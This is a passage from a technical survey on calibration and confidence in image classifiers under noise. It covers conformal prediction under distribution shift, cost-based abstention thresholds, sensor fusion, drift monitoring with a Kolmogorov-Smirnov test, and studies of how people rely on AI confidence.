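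$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 0.934 instead of 0.90. Every calibration set then reached the target, and the mean set size rose from 1.8 labels to 2.7.

### What noise does to the sets

Nine clean images and a noisy one are not exchangeable, because the noisy one is more likely to have a high score, but the threshold stays at 0.70. If noise spreads the probability over more labels, as in the second and third rows of the cat table, the set grows and the user can see that the network is unsure. But noise can also make the network confidently wrong, and then the set contains only "dog", the same set as for a clean photograph of a dog.

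With more classes, spreading can also produce an empty set. At most three labels can each have a probability of 0.30, so if noise leaves ten classes with about 0.1 each, none of them qualifies. A different score avoids this. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, compare $1 - p_y$ with the score behind adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as probable as $y$:

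$$s_y = \sum_{j:\,p_j \ge p_y} p_j$$

With ten slightly unequal probabilities of about 0.1, these sums are about 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, so an APS threshold of 0.95 includes nine labels. Both scores fail on the misleading photograph. The cat's sum is 0.9997, which is above the threshold, so the APS set excludes the cat label.

Sharma and Dutta tested CLIP and two similar models with thresholds set on clean ImageNet photographs and a coverage target of 90%. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, coverage was 65% to 82% with APS and 29% to 45% with $1 - p_y$. On drawings of the ImageNet classes, APS covered about 86% of images overall, but it covered less than 70% for 10 to 12% of the classes and never included the true label for the worst class. Noise that pushes predicted labels towards a few classes, such as "frog", could well cause the same unevenness, though the results on drawings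 are not direct evidence of that.

Empty sets are common when the damage is severe. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), thresholds from clean images gave these results on ImageNet-C:

| Corruption | Set coverage | Mean set size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 5 | 0.746 | 1.36 | 10.3% |
| Contrast, level 3 | 0.600 | 1.30 | 17.1% |
| Contrast, level 5 | 0.053 | 0.32 | 75.7% |

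At level 5 of the contrast corruption, three quarters of the images got no label, so the user at least had a warning. The other quarter got sets of about 1.3 labels on average, and only 22% of those sets contained the true label. The wrong sets are more dangerous than the empty ones because a small set gives the user no such warning.

### Allowing for a known amount of shift

Long and colleagues tested thresholds set on clean images on ImageNet-C under Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog. Under Gaussian noise, the standard method's set coverage fell from 0.87 at severity 1 to 0.50 at severity 5, against a target of 0.90. The method met the two-level guarantee at almost no severity level for any of the three corruptions.

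Their most robust variant raises the threshold in two ways. With $Q_u$ for the calibration score at level $u$ of the sorted list, it uses

$$q = Q_{\,1-\alpha+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}+\rho} + \eta$$

The two extra numbers, $\eta$ and $\rho$, describe how much the noise may change the scores. Every score may rise by up to $\eta$, and a share $\rho$ of the scores may change by any amount. With $\rho = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.002$, the variant kept its two-level guarantee at severity levels 1 and 2 of all three corruptions and lost it as severity rose further.

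The coverage comes at a price in set size, which Long and colleagues report for motion blur at level 1.

| Method | Set coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.874 | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Shift allowance, average guarantee | 0.907 | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Shift allowance, two-level guarantee | 0.960 | 100% | 6.8 |

The operator has to supply $\rho$ and $\eta$, which can't be estimated from clean images. Long and colleagues chose their values so that the variant with the average guarantee would reach 90% at level 1, so its success at that level is partly a result of this choice. They needed labelled corrupted images to check the values, and an operator who had such images could also calibrate on them directly.

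The operator also cannot choose large values of $\rho$ and $\eta$ to be safe. The proof requires $\rho$ to be smaller than $\alpha$, which is 0.1 for a 90% target. Under Gaussian noise at level 5, coverage had dropped by about 40 points, so with $\eta = 0$ the correct $\rho$ would be at least 0.4, which is above that limit. Raising $\eta$ soon puts every label in the prediction set. If the threshold is 0.995, a label needs a probability of at least 0.005 to be included. Adding 0.002 to the threshold lowers this minimum to 0.003, but adding 0.008 raises the threshold to 1.003, which includes all 1,000 labels.

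### Calibrating on unlabelled noisy images

A camera in use collects many noisy images without labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study how to calibrate on such images. The simplest way is to treat the network's predicted labels as correct. This makes the threshold too low, because the predicted label always has the best score. Their improved method, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, keeps the predicted label when the entropy of the network's output is low and substitutes a random label when it is high. Random labels usually have bad scores, so they raise the threshold. The method uses labelled clean images to set the entropy cutoff.

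The source-tuned method was tested with shot noise at five levels, on CIFAR-10-C and on handwritten digits corrupted with the code from MNIST-C, the MNIST equivalent of CIFAR-10-C. The target coverage was 80%. On CIFAR-10-C, the method lost much less coverage than calibration on clean images as the noise became more severe, but its prediction sets grew, especially at the higher levels. On the digits, its coverage at every level was at least as high as that of calibration on labelled noisy images.

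Those results appear as curves. The exact figures are for a custom mixed shift, which combines Gaussian noise with random changes in contrast, brightness and position. Each cell in this CIFAR-10 table gives the coverage and mean size of the prediction sets.

| Strength of shift | Clean labelled images | Network's own labels | Source-tuned | Labelled shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9%, 0.91 | 70.0%, 0.79 | 90.1%, 1.46 | 80.2%, 1.02 |
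| 0.9 | 51.5%, 0.86 | 49.5%, 0.80 | 90.9%, 3.84 | 79.8%, 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0%, 0.83 | 29.1%, 0.79 | 78.4%, 4.84 | 80.0%, 5.06 |

With clean calibration, coverage fell from 75.9% to 30.0% while the sets became slightly smaller, so a user who monitored only set size would not have noticed the drop. The last column shows the set size needed for 80% coverage, which was about five of the ten labels at the strongest shift.

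The source-tuned sets grew, but not by the right amount. At strength 0.9 they were larger than necessary, and at 1.5 coverage fell just short of the target. On MNIST at the strongest shift, coverage was only 52.5%.

The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. Siahkali and colleagues prove that source tuning never lowers coverage compared with using the network's own labels, but they don't prove that it reaches the target. For CIFAR-100 at the mildest shift in their table, the proven lower bound was about 36%, while the measured coverage was 93%. The proofs also assume that each class is as frequent among the noisy images as among the clean ones, and that noise moves the images of each class by a limited distance. A street camera that records fewer pedestrians at night would violate the first assumption. The method also needs a batch of images from the current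 conditions (they used 5,000), so it suits a steady noise level better than one that changes from frame to frame.

With 1,000 classes, the sets became very large. Siahkali and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and fog, aiming for 90% coverage and averaging the results over all five severity levels. Source tuning covered 99.2% of the images with sets of 508 labels on average, because a random label out of 1,000 usually has a very bad score. ECP, an earlier method that scales up all probabilities when the noisy images give high-entropy outputs, had sets of about 45 labels but covered only 82.4%. Calibration on labelled corrupted images required about 145 labels per set, so using random labels accounted for most of the 508. Even so, sets of 145 labels show that the network's outputs did little to narrow down the class of many of these images.

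### Several masks for one object

For an instance segmenter, a prediction set can be a few alternative masks for the same object. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026) start with an image and a user-selected pixel. They run the segmenter with many values of a setting, such as the probability above which a pixel counts as part of the object. The segmenter may merge two neighbouring fields in a satellite image at one value and separate them at another.

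The calibration step looks for the smallest group of values that gives a good mask for enough objects. Suppose there are five calibration objects and the allowed failure rate is 20%. One value gives a good mask for objects 1, 2 and 3, and another for objects 3 and 4. Together they succeed on four of the five, so the system uses both values and returns two masks for each new query. It then removes near-duplicates, which leaves one mask when the two agree, and recalculates the intersection over union (IoU) it can guarantee. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, at least one of the masks exceeds that IoU with the true mask.

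| Task | Promised IoU | Target | Mask sets | Single best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm fields | 0.696 | 80% | 79.7% | 66.3% |
| Cells | 0.760 | 80% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Vehicles | 0.842 | 90% | 84.3% | 66.1% |

The main version of the guarantee holds only as the number of calibration objects grows without limit. The vehicle test had 105 calibration queries and 121 test queries, which may explain why it missed its target. Lu and colleagues also give a version that holds for finite samples. Neither version can guarantee masks that the segmenter cannot produce. For the fields, a 90% guarantee at an IoU of 0.8 was impossible because more than 10% of the queries had no mask that reached that IoU at any setting.

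The three experiments used test images without added noise, and the guarantee assumes that calibration and test images come from the same distribution. Noise could make every setting fail on the same object, and then all the masks in the set would be wrong. The method also needs somebody to choose a starting pixel, so it gives no warning about a pedestrian whom neither the user nor the detector has noticed.

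### A very large set compared with abstention

A set of all 1,000 labels always contains the correct one but gives the user no information. Returning this set or an empty one amounts to abstaining in practice, but only the full set counts as covering the correct label. Suppose a network is confident on 600 of 1,000 noisy images, returns one label for each, and gets 540 right. If it returns every label for the other 400, set coverage is 94%. If it returns empty sets for them, set coverage is 54%. A system that abstains on those 400 has an answer rate of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. The user learns the same in all three cases, so set coverage means little without the distribution of set sizes.

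The method that treats the network's own labels as correct is in effect an abstaining classifier, because its prediction sets contained either one label or none. It gave a label for about 80% of the images at every shift strength. At the strongest shift on CIFAR-10, its coverage was 29.1%, so about 63% of the labels it gave were wrong (its selective risk).

Sets between the extremes can be more informative than an abstention. A set of 145 labels rules out the other 855, which could help a program that combines it with other evidence, although a person is unlikely to read the list. An operator might therefore treat empty sets and sets above some length as abstentions and use the rest. The coverage guarantee does not apply to the remaining sets. Errors make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all images, but they could all be among the sets the operator keeps. With an answer rate of $\phi$, the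 error rate among those sets can be as high as $\alpha/\phi$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 10% and $\phi$ is 40%, up to 25% of the kept sets can be wrong, even when the calibration images match the noise exactly. To limit errors among the kept sets, the operator needs a threshold certified for selective risk.

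## Using confidence in downstream decisions

A certified threshold keeps the error rate below a target, but someone still has to choose the target. An operator who knows the costs of an error and of a human review can calculate the threshold from them. This rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow.

### A threshold from costs

Let $L$ be the cost of acting on a wrong label, $r$ the cost of passing the image to a person, and $q$ the probability that the label is right. Acting has an expected cost of $L(1-q)$, so it is the cheaper choice when

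$$L(1-q) < r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If an error carries a loss of 10 and a review carries a loss of 1, the system should act on a prediction when its confidence is above 0.9. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule for any number of classes, with losses scaled so that an error carries a loss of 1.

The rule needs the true probability $q$, but the system has only its reported confidence. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are never available in practice. The table shows the cost per image when the system uses its reported confidence in place of $q$.

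| Reported confidence | Actual accuracy | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the other choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | act | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | act | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | review | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | act | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the system's expected loss is 0.5 but its actual loss is 3, whereas a review would have limited the loss to 1. In the third row, underconfidence leads to an unnecessary review of a label that is almost certainly right. Underconfidence can add at most 1 to the loss, the amount for a review, while overconfidence can add up to 9. When errors cause large losses, an operator who can't get calibrated confidence should therefore prefer an underconfident model.

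The last row is overconfident by seven points, but this doesn't change the decision because 0.99 and 0.92 are both above the threshold. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* that confidence needs to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point for two classes: at a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. ECE counts all gaps between confidence and accuracy, including those that never change a decision, so the model with the lower ECE may still lead to worse decisions. However, relying on this leeway is risky under noise, which can push accuracy far below the threshold while confidence stays well above it.

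The costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Canal and colleagues describe a player who can keep \$20 or give it up to open a box that holds either \$100 or nothing. An AI system gives a confidence $c$ that the box holds the \$100. They set the threshold for opening the box at 25%, but they subtract the \$20 from the win and not from the loss. The player averages $100c$ dollars if she opens the box and has \$20 if she doesn't, so the threshold should be 20%.

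Which of the two models in the 1,000-image example is better also depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. Their threshold of 0.8 is right if an error costs as much as five reviews. Measured in reviews, the total cost for 1,000 noisy images is then $75 \times 5 + 500 = 875$ with model A and $5 \times 5 + 750 = 775$ with model B, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every image. At this threshold, model A is cheaper only if an error costs less than about 3.6 reviews.

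### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

So far, the person who takes over is always right. If the reviewer gets a share $h$ of the images wrong, a review costs $r + Lh$, and the threshold falls to

$$1 - \frac{r}{L} - h$$

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) used labels that crowd workers gave to noisy photographs in 16 categories. The photographs had phase noise, which, unlike camera noise, shifts the wave patterns that make up an image relative to each other. The workers mislabelled 10% of the images at the weakest of four noise levels and 40% at the strongest. With an error cost of 10 and a review cost of 1, the confidence threshold for skipping human review would be 0.9 if reviewers made no mistakes. With the workers' error rates, it would drop to 0.8 at the weakest noise and 0.5 at the strongest.

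Stronger noise can therefore be a reason to act at lower confidence, because passing the image to a reviewer helps less. These thresholds assume that reviewers do as well on the images passed to them as they do on average. They probably do worse, because those images tend to be harder, so the correct thresholds are probably even lower.

### Separate budgets for missed and false detections

An object detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, consider the harm hard to quantify, so they let the operator set a minimum requirement instead. The operator might ask to keep at least 95% of the correct detections, and the program finds the uncertainty threshold that removes the most false ones. The operator can instead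 ask to remove at least 95% of the false detections, and the program keeps as many correct ones as it can.

They also derive how good the selection has to be to avoid making the detector worse overall. Let $C$, $F$ and $M$ be the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, and suppose the threshold removes a share $a$ of the correct ones and a share $m$ of the false ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not fall as long as

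$$a\,(C + F + M) \le m\,F$$

If a detector makes 90 correct and 20 false detections and misses 10 objects, discarding nine correct detections is acceptable only if at least 12 false ones are discarded too. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues report that their method recognises 36 to 60% more failures than conventional thresholds on three driving datasets. The method cannot restore objects missing from the detector's output.

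### Combining a camera with a second sensor

A car may have a thermal sensor as well as a camera. Suppose each gives a probability that a pedestrian is on the road, $p_c$ for the camera and $p_t$ for the thermal sensor, and that "pedestrian" and "clear road" are equally likely beforehand. If the two sensors err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} \cdot \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

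Suppose there is a pedestrian, the thermal sensor reports a confidence of 0.90, and the camera image is so noisy that its "clear road" label is right only 60% of the time.

| Camera | Camera's probability of a pedestrian | Thermal sensor's probability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Calibrated | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| No usable image | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

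The overconfident camera outputs "clear road" with a confidence of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1 against a pedestrian, which outweigh the thermal sensor's odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If the camera's confidence were calibrated, the combined probability of a pedestrian would be 0.86, even with the same wrong label. A camera that has lost all information should output 0.50, which multiplies the odds by one, so the thermal sensor's output alone determines the decision.

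The independence assumption means that, given the true state of the road, an error by the camera makes an error by the thermal sensor neither more nor less likely. Two ordinary cameras on a dark street would violate this assumption. If the second camera repeats the first and both report 0.80, the formula gives odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94, although the evidence supports only 0.80. Combining two calibrated sources can therefore produce an overconfident result. If pedestrians are rare and both sensors already account for that, the product of the odds must also be divided once by the prior odds so that their rarity isn't counted twice.

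Kerrigan and colleagues combined a person's label with a classifier's probabilities in this way. They multiplied the classifier's probability for each class by how often people give that label when the class is the true one. In one example, a person labelled a bear "dog", the classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78, and the combination chose "bear" with a probability of 0.74. The table gives error rates for a VGG-19 network, with the temperature fitted on about 5,000 images at the same noise level.

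| Phase noise | Person | Classifier | Combined, uncalibrated | Combined, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 95 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 110 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 125 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 19.6% |

Calibration reduced the combined error at the three weaker noise levels but made no difference at the strongest, possibly because the person and the classifier more often made the same mistakes at that level. Kerrigan and colleagues measured the dependence between the person's labels and the classifier's, where zero means full independence. It rose from 0.12 at the weakest noise level to 0.31 at the strongest.

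The study also varied the classifier's temperature without changing its labels. The combined error rate approached the classifier's own as the classifier became more overconfident, and the person's as it became more underconfident. This is direct evidence that calibration affects the final error rate on noisy images, though the networks are old and the noise level was known when the temperature was fitted.

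Recent fusion systems for driving learn how much weight to give the camera. *RAF* (2026) estimates the reliability of every camera pixel and suppresses features from unreliable ones before combining them with radar and LiDAR. It assigned low reliability to the whole of a uniformly noisy image. On K-Radar, a driving dataset that includes bad weather, it detected objects better overall than versions without a camera. *UP-Fuse* (2026) similarly uses estimated uncertainty to combine a camera with LiDAR, and reports more robust segmentation when the camera image is degraded. Neither system yet estimates damage to the LiDAR data, so both could give a failing LiDAR too much weight.

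These learned weights are not calibrated class probabilities, so the results support the general idea of weighting sources by reliability but provide little evidence about calibration. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) combines finished detections from several sources according to their uncertainty. The algorithm's advantage over simpler methods grew with noise, but the noise was apparently in the detections, not the images. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a detector can estimate its own uncertainty on a noisy image.

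### Monitoring batches with KS(conf)

Confidence can also reveal changed conditions without labels for the new images. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) stores the confidences from a period when an expert can confirm that the camera is working normally. It then compares each new batch with the stored values using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

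The program first replaces each new confidence with the share of stored confidences below it. In normal operation these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the $m$ shares of a batch sorted as $u_1 \le \dots \le u_m$, the test statistic is

$$D = \max_k \max\left(u_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\; \frac{k}{m} - u_k\right)$$

This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the program raises an alarm when

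$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}}$$

For 100 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, $-\ln(0.005)$ is 5.298, and the threshold is $\sqrt{5.298/200} = 0.163$. Suppose half of the stored confidences are above 0.95. If 30 of the 100 new confidences are above 0.95, the gap is 0.20 and the alarm goes off. If 40 are, the gap is 0.10, which is too small to set off the alarm for a batch of 100 but large enough for a batch of 1,000, where the threshold is 0.051.

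A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be a nuisance, since a camera that completes a batch every minute would produce about 14 false alarms a day. The formula also assumes independent images, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so batches of them would cause false alarms at a rate higher than $\alpha$.

The test can detect changes that don't appear in the answer rate. In the two-class model with one measurement, 80% of the confidences are above 0.99 both at $\sigma = 0.5$ and at $\sigma = 2$, but the full distributions differ by up to 0.37, with the largest gap at a confidence of about 0.999999. If the system stored only three decimals, the largest gap it could measure would be about 0.135, which is below the threshold for 100 images. The system should therefore store confidences at full precision.

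Sun and Lampert tested five networks on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale, noise with a standard deviation of 5 was undetectable for VGG19 and NASNetAlarge, even in large batches, and a standard deviation of 10 was almost undetectable for NASNetAlarge. At higher noise levels, the test became reliable for all five networks. Standard deviations of 5 and 10 are weak noise, since level 1 of Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C corresponds to about 20. Missing such noise does no harm if it leaves accuracy unchanged, but Sun and Lampert used no labels and so could not check whether it did.

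An alarm that responds only to falling confidence would miss some failures. When Sun and Lampert replaced random pixels with black or white, NASNetAlarge's confidence fell until about 60% of the pixels had changed, then rose. The model classified every image made entirely of random black and white pixels as "window screen", with higher confidence than it had on undamaged photographs. Photographs of bobcats, a class missing from the training data, also raised confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected every batch of 1,000 bobcat images, while a test for low mean confidence detected none.

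An alarm shows that the confidences have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. A new mix of objects in front of the camera can also trigger it. And because the test needs a whole batch, the system may have acted on many noisy images before the alarm. The degradation score that Becker and colleagues introduced in 2026 avoids this delay by assessing each image separately. *RAF* also locates the damage within the image, which a batch test can't do.

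### Acting only on certain mammograms

Verboom and colleagues tested whether an AI model can safely make breast screening decisions alone when it is certain (*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Radiological Society of North America release, 2025). The model decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers used 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, setting the thresholds on half of them and testing the strategy on the other half.

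| | Two radiologists for every examination | AI when certain, otherwise two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The model also distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better in examinations where its uncertainty was low, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 compared with 0.87 for the rest. Verboom and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's output for the most suspicious region, because the predicted probability of cancer tended to be overconfident. The result therefore supports abstaining on uncertain cases, which requires ranking cases well by uncertainty, more than it supports the model's calibration.

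The study used ordinary examinations and did not vary image quality. Noise could lower the model's confidence, which would send more examinations to the radiologists and reduce the saving, or it could make the model confident in a wrong answer that no radiologist would check.

### People who see the confidence

A system that passes a case to a person can also show its label and confidence. Whether this helps depends on how the person uses the confidence, and most experiments on this question used tasks without noisy images.

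In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from calibration alone. They showed rain forecasts to 150 people and loan repayment predictions to 175. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People shown the calibrated predictions neither trusted the model more nor followed its predictions more closely than people shown the uncalibrated ones. However, the original errors were small, and the larger errors that noise can cause might have a visible effect.

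Correcting for how people perceive probabilities did change their decisions. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. If they treat 90% as if it were 80%, a system should display 90% to get them to act on 80%. When this correction was added to calibration, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, though reported trust still did not change. Following predictions more closely improves decisions only if the predictions are good. On noisy images, where confidence is often too high already, raising the displayed number could make people accept more errors.

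Nizri and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. In 2022, Barbosa and colleagues showed people class probabilities for ambiguous pictures of animals and found no significant improvement in how appropriately people trusted the classifier. In the same year, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

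People can learn to correct for a system's miscalibration if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, across 50 trials, whether an AI's answer was correct. The pictures gave no useful clue, so people could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. After each trial, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
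|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They had in effect raised their threshold, as an operator would. The task suited this kind of learning because the researchers generated the confidences so that an ideal observer could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Under strong noise, confidence can stop separating right answers from wrong ones. People would also have to learn again whenever the noise level changed, and outside an experiment they may not find out whether a label was right until much later, if at all.

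People can also rely too little on a system. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been about 76% accurate. They were only 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer, although always adopting it should have brought them close to 76%. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The more confident participants were before seeing the AI's answer, the less often they accepted one that contradicted their own.

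Studies with clinicians show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians rated their trust in the AI's outlines at 3.8 out of 5 when they saw its uncertainty and at 3.2 when they didn't. Seeing the uncertainty also made their reviews about seven seconds faster per case, which is useful only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify the extra trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* did not test displayed confidence, but it found that AI support made dental readers more confident in both their right and their wrong answers. For students and general dentists, confidence became a worse indicator of whether an answer was right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed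 their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group in that study read the images twice without AI, so the second look alone may explain some of the change.

These shifts in people's confidence also matter when combining a person's answer with a classifier's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and that this could persist after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on correctness reduced the effect. A reviewer who has seen the classifier's output of "clear road, 98%" is therefore no longer an independent source, and multiplying the reviewer's odds by the classifier's would count part of the classifier's evidence twice. Asking for the reviewer's label before showing the classifier's avoids this for that image.
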